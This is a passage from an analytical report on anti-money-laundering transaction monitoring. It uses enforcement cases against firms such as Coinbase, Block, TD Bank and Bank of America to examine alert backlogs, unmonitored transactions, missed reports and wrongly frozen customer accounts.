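A second 1LoD report from 2026, commissioned by the surveillance software vendor Shield, also covers this kind of surveillance. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Is Cutting Financial Risk Management Costs* (2026), 52% of firms rated false positives a highly significant challenge, with no meaningful improvement since 2024. The two reports give identical percentages for problems with budgets, data and old systems, so they probably use the same survey responses and aren't independent evidence. The report also includes Shield's own figures, which show about a threefold reduction in irrelevant alerts. These figures come from Shield's customers, so they are weaker evidence than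 an independent comparison would be.

A survey could provide much better evidence on false negatives if it asked banks how many automatically closed alerts they had rechecked and how many of those were true cases. If 25 banks had each rechecked 500 alerts and found 50 true cases in total, the average rate would be 0.4%, with a plausible range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The average wouldn't apply to every bank, since their models and customers differ, but a bank with a much higher rate would know that it had a problem.

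## What enforcement records show about missed and unreviewed alerts

Regulators can require a firm to hand over its alert records and to search its old transactions again. Their published orders contain some of the few real counts of alerts that nobody read and transactions that nobody monitored. Regulators mostly publish orders against firms where something went wrong, so the orders show how two-stage systems fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

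### Alerts that waited in the queue

In January 2023, the New York State Department of Financial Services settled with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for $100 million. Half was a penalty, and Coinbase had to spend the other half on compliance. According to the trade publication Payments Dive, activity on the platform was 25 times higher in November 2021 than in January 2020. By late 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million* attributes the backlog partly to too few compliance staff and partly to Coinbase's inability to predict or manage the growing number of alerts. As a result, some suspicious activity went uninvestigated for months, and the law firm Mintz (2023) notes that Coinbase also filed suspicious activity reports late.

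In April 2025, the New York State Department of Financial Services fined Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App, $40 million. According to the department's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025), Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate, and it had introduced new monitoring tools that raised more alerts.

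A backlog this large can come from a fairly small shortage of staff. Block's grew by about 75,000 alerts a year. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each alert and works six productive hours a day for 230 days a year, another 18 reviewers could have stopped the backlog from growing. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and alerts that lead to a report take longer. Once the backlog had reached 169,000, the same 18 would have needed more than two years to clear it, even if their colleagues handled every new alert.

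Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days after an alert to recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to start an investigation and 129 days to file a report. It filed some reports more than a year after the alert. More than half of the average delay therefore seems to have passed before anyone opened a case. Software that helps people write reports faster would have shortened this initial wait only if it freed them to work on the queue.

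### Clearing a backlog too quickly

Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" its remaining backlog. If they split 100,000 alerts equally, each would review about 100, which is less than six days' work at 20 minutes per alert. Coinbase therefore probably had enough people by then, but the regulator found that it did not supervise them enough.

Mondaq's *US crypto exchange consents to $100m DFS settlement for AML compliance failures* reports that an outside audit firm checked a backlog of about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, and more than half failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled, and another failed on 73% of a sample of one kind of alert.

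These are not false negative rates, because an alert can fail a quality check when the reviewer skipped a step or didn't explain the decision, even if the customer was innocent. Suppose half of the 73,000 alerts failed, the contractors had closed all of those, and 4% of them should have led to a report, roughly the rate the Bank Policy Institute found at large US banks. The contractors would then have closed about 1,460 alerts that Coinbase should have reported. The published figures don't show whether the real number was higher or lower.

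TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had over 70,000 backlogged alerts in 2018, and reviewers were handling less than 60% of alerts within the bank's time limits, according to FinCEN's *In the Matter of TD Bank, N.A. and TD Bank USA, N.A.* (2024). When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, part of the response from the bank's global head of anti-money laundering was to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank also hired contractors, and bank employees complained of the contractors' "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work".

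By 2020, the backlog had returned to "green" status, helped by more full-time staff and overtime. But a status based on the number and age of open alerts improves when reviewers close alerts, even if they haven't investigated them properly. A firm that clears a backlog quickly needs to recheck a random sample of the closed alerts, or activity that would have been reported late may never be reported.

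### Transactions that the software never monitored

TD Bank's larger failure was in monitoring, before any alert could reach a reviewer. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. It excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries US wages and bill payments. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme.

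If the software flagged 80% of the crime in the volume it monitored, and crime were spread evenly across all volume, it would have flagged only about 6% of all the crime. Crime isn't spread evenly, and some of the monitored transactions were probably riskier than average, but the bank's monitoring of cash had gaps too. In 2011, managers "paused" a rule for large cash deposits in business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. FinCEN found that the pause prevented over 150 alerts about one group of customers.

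A shortage of reviewers helped to keep these gaps open, because managers turned down changes that would have produced more alerts:

- **High-risk countries:** Managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove countries from the monitoring rules but not add them. For rules on cash machine withdrawals, adding every high-risk country would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%.
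- **Terrorist financing:** In August 2020, the bank dropped a plan to add payments through Zelle, a US instant payment service, to some existing rules because this would have produced too many alerts. It didn't introduce a replacement rule until February 2023.
- **Large transfers:** A rule that the bank did apply to Zelle looked for at least $10,000 arriving in five business days. Zelle limited payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so the rule would rarely notice money from a single sender.

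In the simulations of limited review capacity, a team that was too small let alerts expire. TD Bank instead kept its queue shorter by generating fewer alerts, which is harder for an outsider to notice. FinCEN found that the bank's early tuning focused on cutting false positives and on the share of alerts that led to a report. Switching off a rule that catches real crime can improve both measures if most of the rule's alerts are false.

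When TD Bank began testing a new monitoring system in 2023, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the expected volume of alerts. The old system had not been generating alerts for much of the activity that staff should have reviewed.

Branch employees could have made up for some of the missing alerts, since they can refer unusual behaviour to investigators directly. Employees at TD Bank reported members of a network that moved more than $400 million through the bank. A manager told them not to send further referrals about those people for six months because an investigation was already under way. Some employees took instructions like this to mean that the activity was acceptable.

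Correct decisions also had little effect if nobody acted on them. From 2018 to 2021, TD Bank customers received more than $5 billion while their accounts were under consideration for closure. Only one person was reviewing closure requests for retail accounts until about mid-2019. When investigators began to clear the alert backlog, closure requests rose by 62.5%, which moved part of the backlog from one team to another.

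TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. The internal messages that FinCEN quotes are still strong evidence that managers knew about the gaps, but they don't show how much crime the bank missed. FinCEN has ordered a search of past transactions for activity the bank should have reported, which could eventually provide a partial count.

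### A count of what faulty rules missed

Coinbase Europe relied on its American sister company, Coinbase Inc., to run its monitoring software. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) in the case against Coinbase Europe reports that 5 of the software's 21 rules had faults. These five rules compared each transaction's blockchain address, which works like an account number, with lists of addresses linked to high-risk activity. The faults caused them to miss some transactions involving addresses on the lists.

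Coinbase Inc. fixed the last of the faults in April 2022, then reran the five rules on the transactions they should have checked over the previous year.

| Step | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions not fully monitored | 30,442,437 | |
| Matches when screened again | 255,125 | 0.84% |
| Transactions that needed review | 184,790 | 72% |
| Suspicious transaction reports filed | 2,708 | 1.5% |

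The repeated screening produced about one report for every 11,200 transactions. This measures first-stage misses in a real system, which tests on old alerts and checks of automatically closed alerts cannot do. The rate in the invented million-transaction example was roughly similar, at about one illicit transaction for every 4,900 unflagged ones.

At ten minutes per review, Coinbase would have spent about 11 hours of review on each report. Lowering the threshold in the million-transaction example took 67 hours of review for each extra crime detected. A report isn't a proven crime, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that repairing a broken rule can be a much better use of reviewers' time than making a working one more sensitive.

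The count leaves out any crime that all 21 rules would have missed even if they had all worked. The other 16 rules were still running on these transactions, so the 2,708 reports are only what the five faulty rules should have added. Calculating the whole system's sensitivity would require the number of reports that came from those 16. One report may also cover several transactions, in which case more than 1.5% of the reviewed transactions were suspicious.

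The number could also be too high. If Coinbase used lists that had grown since the transactions took place, some of the matches would not have raised an alert at the time even if the rules had worked. The Central Bank also says it can't tell whether any reported transaction involved a crime. The reports covered suspicions of drug dealing, ransomware and child sexual abuse material, among other things. Their combined value was just over €13 million, compared with €176 billion for all the unmonitored transactions.

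Coinbase Inc. finished the repeated screening in August 2022, but reviewers didn't start on the results until at least May 2023 and didn't finish until March 2025. By then, some of the transactions were more than three years old. The New York backlog contributed to this delay in repairing the fault at the first stage, since Coinbase was already struggling with its other compliance problems and had decided in June 2022 to deal with some of those first.

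Coinbase Europe's managers also had trouble telling unreviewed alerts apart from missed ones. They had told the Central Bank about a backlog of alerts and kept updating their board on it, but those updates couldn't include transactions that had never raised an alert. In February 2023, American colleagues sent Coinbase Europe a document describing the fault. Nobody there followed it up, and the Central Bank didn't learn of the fault until that November.

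The Central Bank of Ireland announced a fine of about €21.5 million for Coinbase Europe, after a 30% settlement discount (*The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited*, 2025). Before the discount, the fine was €30.7 million, or roughly €11,300 for each late report.

### Penalties in 2026

The largest of the 2026 cases involves Bank of America, which paid $1.21 billion for anti-money-laundering lapses and alleged sanctions violations. The US Treasury announced the penalties in October (Appel, 2026). Regulators found that the bank had delayed reports on more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions (International Business Times UK, 2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, had criticised the bank's monitoring, models, investigations and staffing in an earlier order (OCC, 2024).

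In June, Bank of America's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, agreed to pay $7.5 million for failing to file hundreds of reports over more than four years. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) attributes the missed filings to a known flaw in the bank's monitoring software that Merrill left uncorrected for years.

UBS's US brokerage had also received a warning. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) describes an August order based largely on the brokerage's failure to make changes after a 2018 order. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the brokerage had not monitored more than 50,000 foreign currency transfers worth over $10 billion.

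American Express was also fined $350 million. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that regulators alleged the company failed to properly detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade.

None of these amounts is an error rate. Bank of America reported the $5 billion late, and there is no figure for what it reported on time or never found. The $10 billion at UBS is everything that went unmonitored, and most of it was probably legitimate. A bigger bank also tends to have bigger totals even when its error rates are the same.

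Enforcement cases probably also give a misleading picture of which failures are most common. An examiner can count old alerts in a queue or find a type of payment that the software excludes. But if a reviewer opens an alert on time, misses the crime and writes a plausible reason for closing it, an examiner has to repeat the investigation to find the mistake. Published cases are therefore likely to include more delays and coverage gaps than mistakes of judgement, even if those mistakes let more crime through.

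### Rules on thresholds and human decisions

New York's Part 504, in force since January 2017, requires the firms it covers to test their monitoring software before and after they introduce it, document their rules and thresholds, and keep checking that these still suit their risks. Each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies.

An earlier draft of the rule would have banned firms from changing their monitoring to cope with a shortage of alert reviewers. The regulator left this ban out of the final rule, so firms can still consider workload when they choose a threshold, but they need to be able to justify the choice by the risk.

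When Block screened Bitcoin transactions using one supplier's data, its system raised no alert until a recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets linked to terrorism, and it blocked payments automatically only above 10%. The New York State Department of Financial Services objected that Block had no risk-based analysis to support any threshold above zero. A zero threshold would catch more illicit payments, but it would also flag customers whose connection to a suspicious wallet is very remote.

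Federal guidance on model risk has been less strict. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC advised banks to have independent people validate their models and to compare the models' results with actual outcomes. That comparison works for loan defaults, but banks seldom learn whether the activity behind an alert was money laundering. In a joint statement in April 2021, US regulators discussed how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems and stressed that it didn't have the force of law.

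The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from 10 July 2027, requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them. Customers can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

Closing an alert isn't on that list. A bank could argue that automatic closure needs no human decision because nothing changes for the customer. A regulator could reply that closing an alert is in effect a decision to keep the customer. If the bank's argument succeeds, the rule will mainly protect people from false positives, and fines will remain the main pressure on banks to avoid false negatives.

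Banks can sometimes defend an unconventional method in court. The Dutch central bank ordered the online bank bunq to change its customer checks. bunq relied heavily on customer data instead of questioning each new customer in detail about the purpose of an account. In October 2022, the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that the central bank hadn't shown that this way of establishing an account's purpose broke the law. The ruling leaves banks some freedom to choose their methods, though the tribunal upheld some of the central bank's other criticisms.

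The bunq ruling makes it harder for a regulator to reject a data-driven method just because it is unusual. The tribunal was deciding what the law required and didn't compare how many criminals each approach would catch, so the ruling doesn't show that the method works better. The dispute was also mainly about customer checks, so the ruling gives little guidance on how many alerts a bank may close automatically.

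### Customers wrongly blocked

There is much less official evidence about wrongly blocked customers, but one US case is close to an experiment in removing human review. During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid debit cards for unemployment benefits, and many cardholders reported payments they hadn't made. In July 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations of these claims with an automatic fraud filter, and as a result froze the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong. The bank paid $225 million in penalties to two regulators and had to compensate customers.

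For these cardholders, a false positive could mean losing access to the money they lived on, a far greater harm than the lost sale in the earlier example of the $600 phone. The public findings don't include a full count of correct and incorrect freezes, so they don't provide a false positive rate for the filter.

Bank of America has paid penalties both for freezing innocent people's accounts and for reporting suspicious ones too late. The penalties involved different systems, but a bank that responded to one by changing its alert thresholds would risk the other. Better reviewers could reduce both kinds of error.

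Three months before New York fined Block over unreviewed alerts, CFPB's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025) found that the company's customer service for Cash App was so ineffective that it was unfair under consumer law. Poor customer service makes wrongful blocks worse because people can't get them corrected, but this finding doesn't show how many blocks were wrongful.

US prosecutors have also begun to look at account closures. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) cites reports that they have demanded the names of people who say banks closed their accounts unfairly, along with the banks' reasons. These investigations don't yet establish that any closure was a mistake, and a bank can close an account for reasons unrelated to an alert.

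Court rulings rarely establish whether a bank was wrong to suspect a customer, because a bank can be wrong without having broken the law. In England, Jayesh Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed his payments because it suspected money laundering. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2012. The bank had to show that its staff had actually been suspicious, but not that Shah had laundered money. US law also protects banks from being sued over the suspicious activity reports they file.

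Customers' right under EU law to challenge automated decisions could produce better evidence after July 2027. If banks had to publish how many customers challenged a decision and how many succeeded, regulators would have a minimum count of wrongful refusals and closures. That count would leave out people who gave up or never learned why the bank had turned them away.
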